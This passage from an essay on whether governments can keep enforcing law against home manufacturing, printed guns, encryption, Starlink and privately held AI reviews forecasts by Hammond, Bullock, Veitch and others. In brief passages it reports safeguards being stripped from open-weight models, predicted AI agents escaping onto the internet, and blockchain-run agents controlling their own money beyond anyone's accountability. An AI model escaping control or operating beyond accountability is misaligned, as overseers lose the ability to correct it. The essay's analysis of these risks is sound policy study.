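Energy use could reveal large-scale production. By Freitas's figures, a kilogram of acetylene, a possible feedstock, holds chemical energy equivalent to about 19 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A household that made enough acetylene for a full year's output would need roughly 82,000 kilowatt-hours, around eight times what an average American home now uses. The electricity company would notice that much extra use, but not the 19 kilowatt-hours needed for a kilogram of drugs.

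Land would be the easiest thing to keep taxing, because nobody can copy it, hide it or take it abroad. Freitas expected people to spend some of their savings on better locations, which would raise land prices and give governments more to tax. The state could also still seize the house of a homeowner who refused to pay a fine. But neither power would help it discover what people were making at home.

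Governments could gain a new point of control in the machines themselves. Hanson expected that any company owning the technical standards for home plants would have "a commanding position in the economy", as Microsoft and Intel did with personal computers. A government could regulate that company instead of thousands of manufacturers. It could also register machines, as Freitas suggested, or require them to accept only approved designs. Early machines might also be easy to track. According to a discussion published by the Foresight Institute, a nanofactory would contain more moving parts and computers than a typical $100 million factory. That complexity might make the first few expensive, but would matter much less once machines could copy themselves.

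Attempts to control 3D printers show two limits of this approach. The first is that many machines may escape the rules. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that California will require new printers to block gun parts but will exempt existing machines. The Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 3 million existing printers worldwide. The other limit is political. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) called New York's similar requirement surveillance and censorship of everyone who uses a printer. Software that checks every design avoids home inspections, but it still lets the state control what people make at home.

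### Who would do the policing?

If the police can't enforce a law, other people may try. In *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing*, Thomas Cowper (2006) argued that denying the police advanced technology would not protect liberty, because frightened citizens would demand protection from someone else. His example was the US-Mexico border, where private groups such as the Minutemen ran their own patrols. Some used camera drones, which the police there did not use. He also noted that the military and private security companies had taken on larger domestic roles after the September 2001 attacks.

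Nanofactories would make vigilantes more dangerous by letting them arm themselves like soldiers. Cowper preferred the police to soldiers, private guards and vigilantes because only the police swear to uphold everyone's civil liberties. Soldiers train to defeat enemies, private guards answer to whoever pays them, and vigilantes protect their own group. He proposed a network in which all three groups would work with the police.

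Cowper was probably right that weaker policing would not leave everyone free to do as they liked, because some people would face neighbours or hired guards who used force without the state's permission. The state's monopoly on legitimate force, which Weber described, would weaken along with the police. Cowper's case for giving the police more powerful tools is less convincing, because an oath protects people only if someone can check whether officers keep it, and he didn't explain who would oversee his network.

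### Cheap weapons and cheap sensors

Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* advises readers to assume that someone will eventually escape regulation and build new weapons, but adds that the same low-cost manufacturing would make surveillance equipment cheaper. With cheaper cameras, the state could watch far more homes than its inspectors could visit.

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to weigh these effects against each other. They divided the consequences of atomically precise manufacturing into wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel and everything else, and asked whether each would be good or bad for humanity, but didn't quantify any of them.

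Umbrello and Baum judged that molecular manufacturing would make violence by terrorists and other rogue actors worse, because small groups could build powerful arsenals and hide them more easily. But better sensors could help governments find those arsenals, and few people want to cause destruction on a global scale. Countries might also give up some of their nuclear weapons if precision weapons became cheap. Umbrello and Baum therefore tentatively expected a benefit for military affairs as a whole.

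Umbrello and Baum could not decide whether the effect on surveillance would be good or bad. Tiny, cheap sensors could reduce crime and convince terrorists that an attack would fail. They could also help an oppressive government find its critics, or help citizens record police abuses. Much would depend on the government a country already had. Umbrello and Baum thought the new wealth could fuel fighting between factions where government was weak, and oppression where it was authoritarian.

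They add up the effects separately and acknowledge that this may miss connections between them. One such connection matters a great deal for law enforcement, because they count on better surveillance to limit violence by small groups, and the sensors that would find a hidden weapons workshop could also find a dissident's printing press.

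## What happened when people could already get round the state at home?

Nobody can test these arguments on a nanofactory, but for more than thirty years people have owned less powerful machines that can help them get round the law. Home computers can encrypt messages and send digital money, 3D printers can make guns, and a satellite dish can reach the internet when a government has shut the network down. People made confident forecasts about all of these technologies, and most of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

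### Forecasts from the early internet

Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988 and later recalled reading it aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992. He started from public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange messages that nobody else can read and prove that a message came from the holder of a certain key without giving a name. If the network also hid where messages came from, two people could do business for years without learning who the other was. They would trust each other because of the reputation attached to each key, and a tax office would be unable to see their income or tell who owed tax. May expected computers to become fast enough within ten years to make the change "essentially unstoppable". He admitted that it would help extortionists and could create markets for assassination.

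In a 1990s interview republished by Elon University, May said that the technology "nukes tax collection". The interviewer suggested that a digital IRS might develop new surveillance methods to counter each new disguise. May dismissed the idea, saying that "encryption always wins".

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) that they had no sovereignty online. He argued that law depends on physical coercion and that online identities have no bodies to coerce. But he also wrote that internet users would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This concession undermined most of his argument, because everyone online has a body.

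In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* editor William Rees-Mogg based an economic theory on how much organised force earns for whoever controls it. An army can profitably hold a farming valley or a factory town because the wealth cannot leave, and its owners will pay taxes to keep it. If most wealth consists of information and encrypted money, its owners can earn and store it anywhere, so controlling territory brings in much less. Governments would then have to treat residents as customers and charge them no more than government services were worth. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments' capacity to tax to fall by 50 to 70%, and nation-states to break up into smaller jurisdictions. They also expected more crime, because the falling returns to large-scale violence would make small-scale violence more profitable.

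The book predicted that by 2025 the online economy would have many millions of participants and no taxes. It was right about the participants, but taxes across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged about 34% of GDP in 2024, slightly more than when the book came out. The prediction left out Barlow's concession that states still have power over the physical world. A programmer can move her savings abroad in seconds, but officials can still take the house she lives in.

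### Governing through intermediaries

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu answered the forecasters in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). Internet users depend on intermediaries such as service providers, search engines and card companies, and those companies have offices and bank accounts in some country. That country's government can therefore enforce its laws through them, as it collects income tax through employers.

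*Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), a book review, goes through the nine cases the book uses. In one, a French court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo protested that it could not sort its visitors by country, but it had assets in France that the court could seize, and it took the auctions down. In another, a venture on Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower six miles off the British coast, tried to store data beyond the reach of any government. It failed partly because other companies would not deal with businesses based there.

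Another reviewer, Movius (2007), noted that the court in the Yahoo case had asked the company to block French visitors, but Yahoo removed the auctions for everyone, so French law ended up limiting what Americans could buy. A state that controls an intermediary can extend its power well past its own border.

Determined users could still get round most of these controls. Goldsmith had argued in a Financial Times article about Yahoo that this mattered little, because no border control is perfect or needs to be. Movius thought Goldsmith and Wu dismissed such users too quickly, since the people who get round a control may be the ones who shift the balance of power.

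Kerr's answer is more useful because it gives conditions under which each side would be right. Copyright law can work even if millions of people copy music, provided enough others pay for it, but Chinese censorship fails if millions can ignore it. Kerr also listed failures that Goldsmith and Wu could have chosen instead. In 2004 US prosecutors charged only 94 people under the main federal hacking law, and illegal gambling sites were taking about $6 billion a year from Americans. He concluded that law works best online when it targets businesses, needs only partial compliance, and relies on measures that are cheap and politically acceptable. Laws that need nearly everyone to comply, including people determined to break them, have the worst prospects. Any verdict is temporary, because technology can favour one side for a few years and then the other.

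### Printed guns

Gun laws are close to Kerr's hard case, because one determined person can do a lot of harm. In 2013 an American activist, Cody Wilson, released the first openly shared design for a printable gun. Arizmendi, Pronk and Choi (2014) predicted in *Services No Longer Required* that such machines would threaten the state's monopoly on force. People accept that monopoly partly because the state protects them better than they could protect themselves. If a group could print an assault rifle and its ammunition within a day, it might stop needing the state's protection or fearing its police. Arizmendi and his co-authors wondered what would happen in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, large parts of which the Brazilian state already barely governed.

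Americans have made more guns at home since then. The Los Angeles Times reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These figures include guns assembled from kits of nearly finished parts, and the Justice Department did not say how many were made with printers. Police also got better at recognising and reporting these weapons. The federal firearms bureau, the ATF, handles more than 600,000 requests a year to trace guns, so home-made guns were still less than 5% of those traced.

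The government first targeted the kit sellers. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treated many kits as firearms, so sellers needed licences and had to put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. Manufacturers and gun owners sued. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. The challengers had attacked the whole rule, so the Court only had to decide whether federal law allows the ATF to regulate at least some kits and unfinished parts. Local governments also sued sellers. Polymer80, a leading kit maker, agreed in 2023 to pay Los Angeles $5 million and to stop selling kits without serial numbers in California.

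The number of home-made guns that police reported rose by about a third in 2022, but by only about 7% in 2023, the first full year of the rule. One year is too short to give the rule much credit, but Goldsmith and Wu would have predicted the slowdown. A company that officials could find still did most of the manufacturing, even though the kits had looked like home production.

Buyers of parts also leave records. In 2024 a New York court sentenced a Brooklyn software engineer to ten years in prison over guns he had built at home, after investigators looked into people buying parts online.

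*VanDerStok* has much less effect on guns printed from plastic filament, because no kit seller is involved. Federal law still lets most adults make a gun for their own use. States have therefore targeted the files and the printers. According to *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime*, Washington State has restricted printed guns and their design files, and California has sued websites that host the files. A federal appeals court has found that regulating the distribution of such files may not violate the Constitution, which gives other states more room to regulate them.

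Laws on the printers themselves will take years to have any effect. New York's requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if its experts decide the technology isn't ready. California's governor signed a similar law in September 2026, but *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that ASTM International, a private standards body, must first write a technical standard. If ASTM published one in mid-2027 and the state approved it at once, the restriction would reach shops in about mid-2030 if the state then used all the time the law allows. If no standard appears by July 2029, the state can stop looking for one. Lawmakers also dropped a plan to fine manufacturers up to $25,000 per violation.

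The 2014 forecast has held up poorly so far. Resistance fighters in Myanmar used printed guns after the 2021 military coup, but switched to conventional weapons when they could get them. Americans have little reason to rely on printed guns when they can choose from hundreds of millions of factory-made ones. Printing has undermined the law more for one product, the small device that turns a pistol into a machine gun. Federal law has banned these devices for decades, but production has surged in the last few years because they are so easy to print. Buyers have no legal alternative, and the crude printed version is good enough for them.

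### Encrypted money and encrypted phones

May was right about the mathematics. Police generally cannot break well-designed encryption, and billions of people now use it every day in messaging apps. Wiretaps once let officers hear whole conversations, but now they often yield only scrambled data.

He was much less right about money. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, lets people pay each other without a bank, but unlike cash, it depends on a permanent public ledger of every payment. The ledger shows addresses instead of names. An investigator who can connect one address to a person, perhaps because that person sold coins through an exchange that checks identity documents, can follow the payments forwards and backwards from there.

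In May 2021 the operator of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid 75 bitcoins to criminals who had locked its computers. A month later the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of them. In 2022 it seized more than 94,000 bitcoins, worth about $3.6 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Investigators had had six years to study a record of transactions that the thief couldn't erase. In October 2025 the department filed to take ownership of another 127,271 bitcoins already in its custody, then worth about $15 billion, in a fraud case against the head of a Cambodian conglomerate.

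American cryptocurrency brokers now have to report their customers' sales to the IRS, starting with sales made in 2025. Employers similarly report wages, but they also withhold tax, which brokers usually don't do.

Governments chose to announce these successes, so they reveal little about how many people get away with it. Some plainly do. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Investigators could follow much of the money on the public ledger, but American police cannot arrest people whom another government protects. They completed the first two of the four steps of enforcement but not the last.

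Encrypted phones failed their users in a different way. Criminals in Europe bought phones from EncroChat, a company that marketed them as especially secure. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into the company's system and read messages for weeks before it noticed. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted about 60,000 users and, by June 2023, 6,558 arrests. The police didn't have to break the encryption itself, because each phone had to show its owner readable messages and the company had access to all the phones.

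The FBI went further and secretly ran its own phone company. Its product, ANOM, sent the bureau a copy of every message. Criminals bought about 12,000 of the phones, and by the time police ended the operation in June 2021, they had collected 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests. Few criminals can write or check encryption software, so most had to trust a supplier, whereas May's manifesto assumed that people would trust the mathematics.

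Police would find it much harder to do the same to an app with a billion users, nearly all of them innocent. But a government can still put pressure on the company that runs it. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its most secure form of cloud storage from British customers after the government had reportedly ordered it to provide access. Britain weakened encryption for millions of people by pressing one company, though people can still get encryption software that no company controls.

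### Iran and the satellite dish

Satellite internet seemed to let people under a hostile government avoid intermediaries, because the dish connects directly to a satellite and the signal never passes through a local company. In *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink* (2026), Dinah van der Geest writes that people had presented such systems as borderless and immune to state power. Iran tested that claim twice in 2026, on a population of about 90 million.

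The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and lasted into late January. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reports that it lasted 2,093 hours, the longest national shutdown on record. Connectivity fell to about 1% of normal.

Iran could do this because the state owns almost all of the country's telecoms industry and foreign traffic passes through an international gateway. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) found that the method had changed since 2019, when Iran withdrew some of the announcements that other networks use to reach its own. In 2026 it left 80 to 88% of these announcements in place and discarded the traffic, so monitors that rely on the announcements missed the shutdown. A few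 networks that seemed to stay online were using foreign connections that did not pass through the point where the state blocked traffic.

Iranians who wanted to stay online could use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. An Iranian activist quoted in The Straits Times' *How Starlink is helping Iranians evade wartime internet blackout* (2026) estimated that the country had 50,000 terminals, or one for every 1,800 people. Smugglers had brought them in and sold them for thousands of dollars each. Many owners shared their connections, but even if 20 people used each terminal, only about 1% of the population would have been online. One smuggler in Hindustan Times' *A smuggling network is keeping the internet running in Iran via Starlink* (2026) had sent in about a dozen terminals since January.

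The government hunted for dishes with drones, raided sellers and jammed signals. An Iranian official claimed in Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink* that jamming had disrupted about 80% of Starlink's data packets during the winter unrest. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but van der Geest gives a range of 30 to 80%. Police told TRT Haber's *İran polisi* in August that they had seized 997 devices and detained 163 people in four months. If the activist's estimate of the number of terminals is right, police found only about 2% of them.

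Fear probably did more than the searches to limit Starlink use. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Calls Starlink A ‘Tool Of War’* (2026) lists penalties of six months to two years in prison for having a terminal, up to five years for importing one, and possibly death if prosecutors add a charge of espionage. In January the government had crushed the protests, killing tens of thousands of people by the Western estimates Ynetnews cites. After that, many people would refuse a terminal even if the chance of discovery were small.

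Still, a few people with terminals could send out videos for everyone else, and protesters used Starlink to document killings that the shutdown would otherwise have hidden. By Kerr's test, Iran got enough compliance to stop most people from organising online, but not enough to keep its conduct secret.

Starlink didn't remove the intermediary either. SpaceX can locate a terminal and switch it off, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, noted that the company had disabled more than 2,500 unauthorised ones elsewhere. Iran has spent years asking the agency to make the United States and Norway, which handles some of the network's filings, stop the service over its territory. It hasn't succeeded, so Iranians with a dish depend on an American company's policy instead of their own government's. A state can also use the terminals it seizes. In November the Washington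 Post reported that Iran's military had used Starlink during the war. In ETV Bharat's *Iran Says Seized Starlink Devices 'Legitimate Spoils'* (2026), a government spokesman would not confirm this but said that the authorities could do what they liked with captured equipment. SpaceX denied that Iran had used the service to attack American targets.

The shutdown was expensive, but estimates of its cost vary widely. Ynetnews gives estimates of $30 million to $40 million a day, or up to about $3.5 billion for the whole 88 days. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun cites just over $6 million a day, which would total roughly $500 million. The government reduced the disruption by leaving some officials and favoured professions connected. It kept everyone else offline for more than six weeks after the ceasefire of 8 April, then began restoring access on 26 May under growing public pressure.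 Measured connectivity soon climbed to 86% of normal, but one monitoring group said actual traffic was only about 10% because censorship remained heavy.

Iranian officials don't think they have won for good. In September a deputy technology minister warned that Starlink could end the state's control of the internet if it became widespread. He added that the authorities might have to cut off the electricity in the next crisis.

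### How far a nanofactory would resemble these cases

Of the three, a printed gun is the most like a nanofactory's product, because someone turns a file into a banned object at home. American officials have coped partly because kit buyers needed a seller and factory guns were better. A nanofactory that made complete, high-quality weapons from bulk chemicals would remove both advantages. The conversion devices are therefore a better guide to nanofactories than the guns are, because people already make them cheaply and well enough, despite a long-standing ban.

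Bitcoin thieves could be caught because coins are of little use until their owner spends them, and at that point an exchange, a shop or an estate agent can report the transaction. That method would fail against someone who made shoes or drugs in a nanofactory, because they would already have what they wanted and there would be no transaction to report. The encrypted phones suggest a more promising method for the police. EncroChat's customers could not check the inside of their handsets, and most people would be equally unable to check a nanofactory, so an agency that secretly supplied black-market machines could learn what every buyer made.

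A Starlink terminal is like an early nanofactory that cannot copy itself and that its manufacturer still controls. Smugglers have to carry in each one, which keeps prices high and numbers low. If terminals could copy themselves, the 50,000 in Iran would outnumber the country's people after 11 doublings. A terminal also needs a clear view of the sky and gives off a radio signal, while a nanofactory could work in a cupboard.

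Governments would probably keep more control over violence than over what people made and consumed in private, at least when acting after the harm was done would be soon enough. Someone who fires a home-made gun in the street gives the police a crime scene, witnesses and often a weapon to examine, while a person who makes a drug and takes it alone gives them none of these.

The last difference is what a state would have to give up. Iran's rulers accepted a large economic loss for 88 days because they thought they were fighting for survival. New York and California, which face no such threat, have written printer laws with long delays and escape clauses. A ban on nanofactories would deny people cheap medicine, tools and clothing, while neighbouring countries that allowed the machines would grow richer. A frightened dictatorship might keep such a ban for years, but an elected government would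 more likely license the machines and try to control what they make.

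## Why might powerful AI in private hands outrun governments?

Governments can license machines and check what people make with them only if officials can keep up with the people they regulate. In his 2023 *AI and Leviathan* essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond doubted that they could. He argued that AI would spread through companies and households much faster than through government agencies, and that people would then turn to private organisations for much of what the state does now. The first period in his forecast, 2024 to 2027, is nearly over.

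### Why private organisations would move first

Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People could respond by giving up on privacy, lining their walls and clothes with lead, or having the government ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. They couldn't rely on everyone agreeing to leave the glasses at home, because each person would gain from owning a pair whatever the others did. AI already has some similar uses, such as recognising people by the way they walk or working out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

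In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond explains the size of governments with a theory that the economist Ronald Coase developed for companies. Hiring outsiders has transaction costs, because someone has to find them, agree terms and check their work. A company employs its own staff when that is cheaper. Similarly, a factory and its neighbours could in principle bargain over its smoke, but it costs less for a government to tax it. If AI agents could find everyone affected, negotiate a deal and monitor it for almost nothing, people would need the government for fewer of these jobs.

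Coase's theory could also predict bigger governments. Suppose a city pays $6 million a year to inspect restaurants and $4 million to supervise its inspectors. A contractor would charge $7 million, but writing and policing the contract would cost another $5 million, so the city does the work itself. If AI halves the cost of contracting, the contractor becomes cheaper, at $9.5 million against $10 million. But if AI also halves the cost of supervision, the city's own inspectors cost only $8 million, so the city keeps them. Hammond accepted that AI could expand or shrink bureaucracies. His conclusion therefore depends on private organisations adopting AI sooner than governments.

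Hammond expected private users of AI to outrun governments because the law restricts governments more tightly. If software could detect lies almost perfectly from a video of someone's face, the police might not be allowed to use it, because the US Constitution protects suspects from having to incriminate themselves. Federal law also limits lie-detector tests by private employers, but a manager could secretly run the software during a video call, and the employee would struggle to prove it. Hammond also listed obstacles that slow the American government down, including old computer systems, purchasing rules, court challenges and public-sector unions.

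*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how public bodies often lack the knowledge, equipment and money to use AI well, while companies adopt it readily. As a result, work that used to belong to accountable institutions moves to companies. Even when regulators order a company to disclose how its system works, they may be unable to tell whether the disclosure is accurate.

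### Airports and taxis

Hammond uses airport security as a model for the future. Travellers barely noticed it before September 2001, when attacks by 19 hijackers led to stricter screening for everyone. He compares this to peanut bans, which many shared places impose even though fewer than 2% of Americans have the allergy. Few people would use AI to hurt others, but if any visitor might carry a device that steals passwords or reads private thoughts from faces, many schools, offices and shops would want to screen everyone. Private owners can do this more easily than a government can because they can turn away anyone who refuses their terms. Hammond expected people to choose among many such places, each with its own rules and services.

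American airports are a weak example of private rule. As Hammond notes, public bodies own most of them. Federal officers do most of the screening, and police arrest anyone who forces their way through. A private owner's power to exclude people also depends on courts and police to remove trespassers. In Weber's terms, private owners use force only with the state's permission.

Taxis are a better example. Cities used to control who could drive a taxi and what the driver could charge. Uber and Lyft built apps that matched drivers with passengers, set prices, tracked journeys and collected ratings, so the companies were doing much of a regulator's work. Hammond says taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Taxi drivers resisted, sometimes violently, but passengers liked the new service too much for most cities to stop it.

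But New York regained control. Its taxi commission licenses Uber drivers too, and in 2018 the city voted to cap the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers. Officials could enforce rules through Uber because it had a record of every journey and an office they could visit. Hammond's example shows that a popular private service can force a government to rewrite its rules, but it is poor evidence that the service will replace the government.

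### Overloaded agencies and private courts

Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation predicts that the most serious damage to American agencies will come between 2032 and 2035. Regulators will be unable to track a fast-growing economy, and some will receive so many automated requests that they stop working. New medicines will pile up awaiting approval, so patients will buy them on grey markets. Tax revenue will fall as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants invent partnerships too complicated to audit.

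Courts would have a similar problem. Suppose 100,000 people in one district each have a one-in-ten chance of winning $1,000 from a company. Each claim is worth $100 on average, so nobody sues if preparing a case costs $500. If AI cuts that cost to $5, they all have a reason to sue, and a court that hears 10,000 cases a year would need ten years to get through them. A $100 filing fee would remove the incentive, but it would also keep out people with strong cases but little money.

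Hammond expected people to take many of these disputes to private arbitrators, whose AI judges could read all the evidence and decide a case in an afternoon. Insurers and online platforms would check the safety of food, workplaces and products more thoroughly than government inspectors could. In the late 2030s, neighbourhoods would buy drones and link their doorbell cameras into private surveillance networks. After 2040, some cities would reorganise as companies, and the United States would be a failed state apart from scattered small jurisdictions, some of them flourishing.

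Hammond also gives a good reason to doubt that such a patchwork would last. Small jurisdictions are vulnerable to conquest, so those that merged with their neighbours, agreed on common laws and shared the cost of defence would tend to beat those that stayed separate. This is how he explains the growth of European nation-states out of small kingdoms and principalities after the invention of printing. He was an anarchist as a teenager but changed his mind because he concluded that anarchy would quickly turn back into centralised government. In his forecast, strong states eventually use AI to conquer failed ones. A period of weak states might therefore be temporary, but the European transition included decades of war.

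### The forecast for 2024 to 2027

Hammond expected the "vast majority" of online content to be synthetic within a few years. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It would probably be higher for pages from 2026 alone, since AI writing has become more common each year.

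Pew's figures are rough. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that only 10 to 15% of pages carried a publication date, and that the sample probably under-represents sites that require a login, so it provides little information about social media. However, the count includes pages that people wrote and AI substantially edited. A separate study using different data also found 35% for newly published websites. Hammond predicted the direction of the change correctly but expected so large a change too early.

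Hammond was closer to right about automated traffic. The Japanese media blogger kaztaira (2026), in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*, reports that data from the internet company Cloudflare showed bots generating more web traffic than people in June 2026, partly because of AI agents. Hammond expected open platforms to start restricting access to keep bots out, and some have. The news site The Record reported in November that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. LinkedIn took the milder step of letting users report AI-written posts, and more than a million people have done so. Hammond also predicted that conversation would shift heavily to encrypted channels that verify each user as human, but most large platforms still let people join without proving they are human.

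He predicted, largely correctly, that companies would find language models easy to add to their existing systems and would use them for routine work. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. His prediction of job losses on the scale of the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s is harder to judge, because companies cut jobs for many reasons and may find it convenient to blame AI.

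Hammond predicted that several AI agents would escape onto the internet and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. In the nearest case so far, a person launched the attack with the help of AI, whereas Hammond had imagined malware spreading by itself. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), the attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October. Public reports said the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

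Hammond also expected a worldwide rush to nationalise computing and telecoms, but the larger powers have mostly turned to trade restrictions. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely through data centres abroad. China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. As he predicted, news publishers and film studios have fought AI companies, mainly through copyright lawsuits, though some publishers have also sold them licences. His claim that the public would be confused, panicked and entertained is too vague to check.

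Most of these predictions describe the conditions in which governments would lose their functions. He expected the losses themselves to come later, so even a perfect record up to 2027 would be limited evidence for them. One early prediction, that society would become harder for outsiders to understand, bears directly on enforcement. American officials already have this problem with open-weight models.

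### Models that anyone can download

Nobody knows how many Americans use Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites August figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models. Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process). OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its figures also leave out people who run downloaded models on their own computers. *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese models dominated worldwide usage rankings on sites such as Hugging Face, where people download models.

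Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies can also retrain open-weight models on their own data, which gives them more control than a closed service. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that Airbnb built a customer-service agent on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cursor's maker based its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, and disclosed this only after Composer 2 was released. Inspectors can't easily identify the model inside a product if its own customers can't.

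Hammond expected the gap between open and closed models to widen by around 2030, but so far it has stayed fairly small. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The gap is sometimes shorter for dangerous skills. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. The House committees reported that by September a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs at a comparable level. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing time can remove its safeguards.

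Legislatures act much more slowly than open AI models catch up with closed ones. California's law on 3D printers may take about 45 months from signing to affect the printers on sale. If a law against some new AI capability took that long, and open models stayed seven months behind closed ones, people could download the capability for more than three years before the law took effect.

Governments can still influence large companies that use downloadable AI models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Governments have less influence over a person running a copy on a home computer, who, unlike Cursor, has no government relations to protect and no product for officials to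 inspect. The committees noted that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, so officials would find it much harder to trace than the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove.

The committees mainly worried about external sovereignty, because Americans might come to depend on technology from a rival state. Uren called their warnings about specific security risks "a bit handwavy" and noted that DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted. But a model's nationality makes little difference to internal sovereignty, because an American open-weight model, which the committees want the government to support, would be as hard to recall from a criminal's computer as a foreign one.

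### The absent Leviathan

Bullock, Hammond and colleagues later explained how governments could lose their authority without being overthrown. They used artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean AI at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. If AGI reaches individuals and private groups much faster than it reaches the government, the state could become an absent Leviathan. It would still hold elections and pass laws, but people would get better service elsewhere and see less reason to obey it. Hostile groups could also use AGI to disrupt elections or coordinate an insurgency.

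They expected AI to change government through three channels:

- **Decisions inside agencies.** One AI agent might check the licensing rules while another looked up court cases and a third contacted outside experts, leaving an official to approve the result. This would be faster and cheaper, but people might not be able to find out why they had lost a benefit or whom to hold responsible. If many agencies used the same model, they would all repeat its mistakes.
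- **The structure of agencies.** Software could take over from the officials who now deal with the public, which would leave a small group at the centre in control of many decisions.
- **Citizens' influence on government.** A "digital twin", an AI model of one voter's preferences, could give that voter's views on far more questions than the voter has time to study. An inaccurate or manipulated twin would mislead the government about what people want.

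Each channel could make a government stronger or weaker. Digital twins, for example, might help legislators understand their voters better. But Hammond also predicted that AI lobbyists and automated callers would flood Congress with messages in the dialects of its members' districts. Legislators who couldn't tell real voters from fake ones might stop listening to either.

Bullock and colleagues also describe a "legibility arms race" between officials and the people they try to observe. Tax inspectors could use AI to find patterns in billions of transactions, while tax evaders could use it to create elaborate chains of companies or fake identities. Even honest users could overwhelm the inspectors if each had several AI agents buying, selling and signing contracts all day. Bullock and colleagues don't estimate how likely either side is to win, or how far government adoption of AI would have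 to lag before the state lost its authority.

### Whether the law can apply to AI at all

The legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that a court can call an action legal or illegal only if it can apply a law to whoever did it. AI agents are not legal persons, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter them, so he calls their behaviour "a-legal", neither legal nor illegal. Companies first develop AI lawfully, or through loopholes, in pursuit of large profits, which he calls "venture legalism". Their systems then start to act in ways that nobody can hold to account. He thinks authoritarian states are equally exposed, because even the strictest government cannot keep out polluted air or a global market crash.

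His clearest example is an AI agent that runs on a blockchain (a shared record kept on many computers) and controls its own money and computing power. Other researchers call this ability "machine sovereignty". Such an agent could keep working even if its creator lost interest or went to prison.

The law can apply to the people who build, run or profit from an AI agent without treating the agent as a person. Veitch compares applying law to AI to "reading a criminal law statute to a horse", but courts have for centuries made owners pay for the damage their horses do. Bullock and colleagues similarly think that an organisation can answer for its AI agents much as it answers for its staff. Veitch's argument is stronger when nobody can identify the people responsible. Even then, the agent needs electricity and computers, and every computer is in some state's territory. The police would still have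 to find enough of those computers, but that is a problem of enforcement more than of how the law classifies AI.

Some of his other evidence points to a lack of political will. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts military, defence and national security uses. The EU chose that exemption and could remove it. Governments also buy surveillance technology from the companies they are supposed to regulate, which gives them a reason to keep its methods secret.

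### How fast governments are adopting AI

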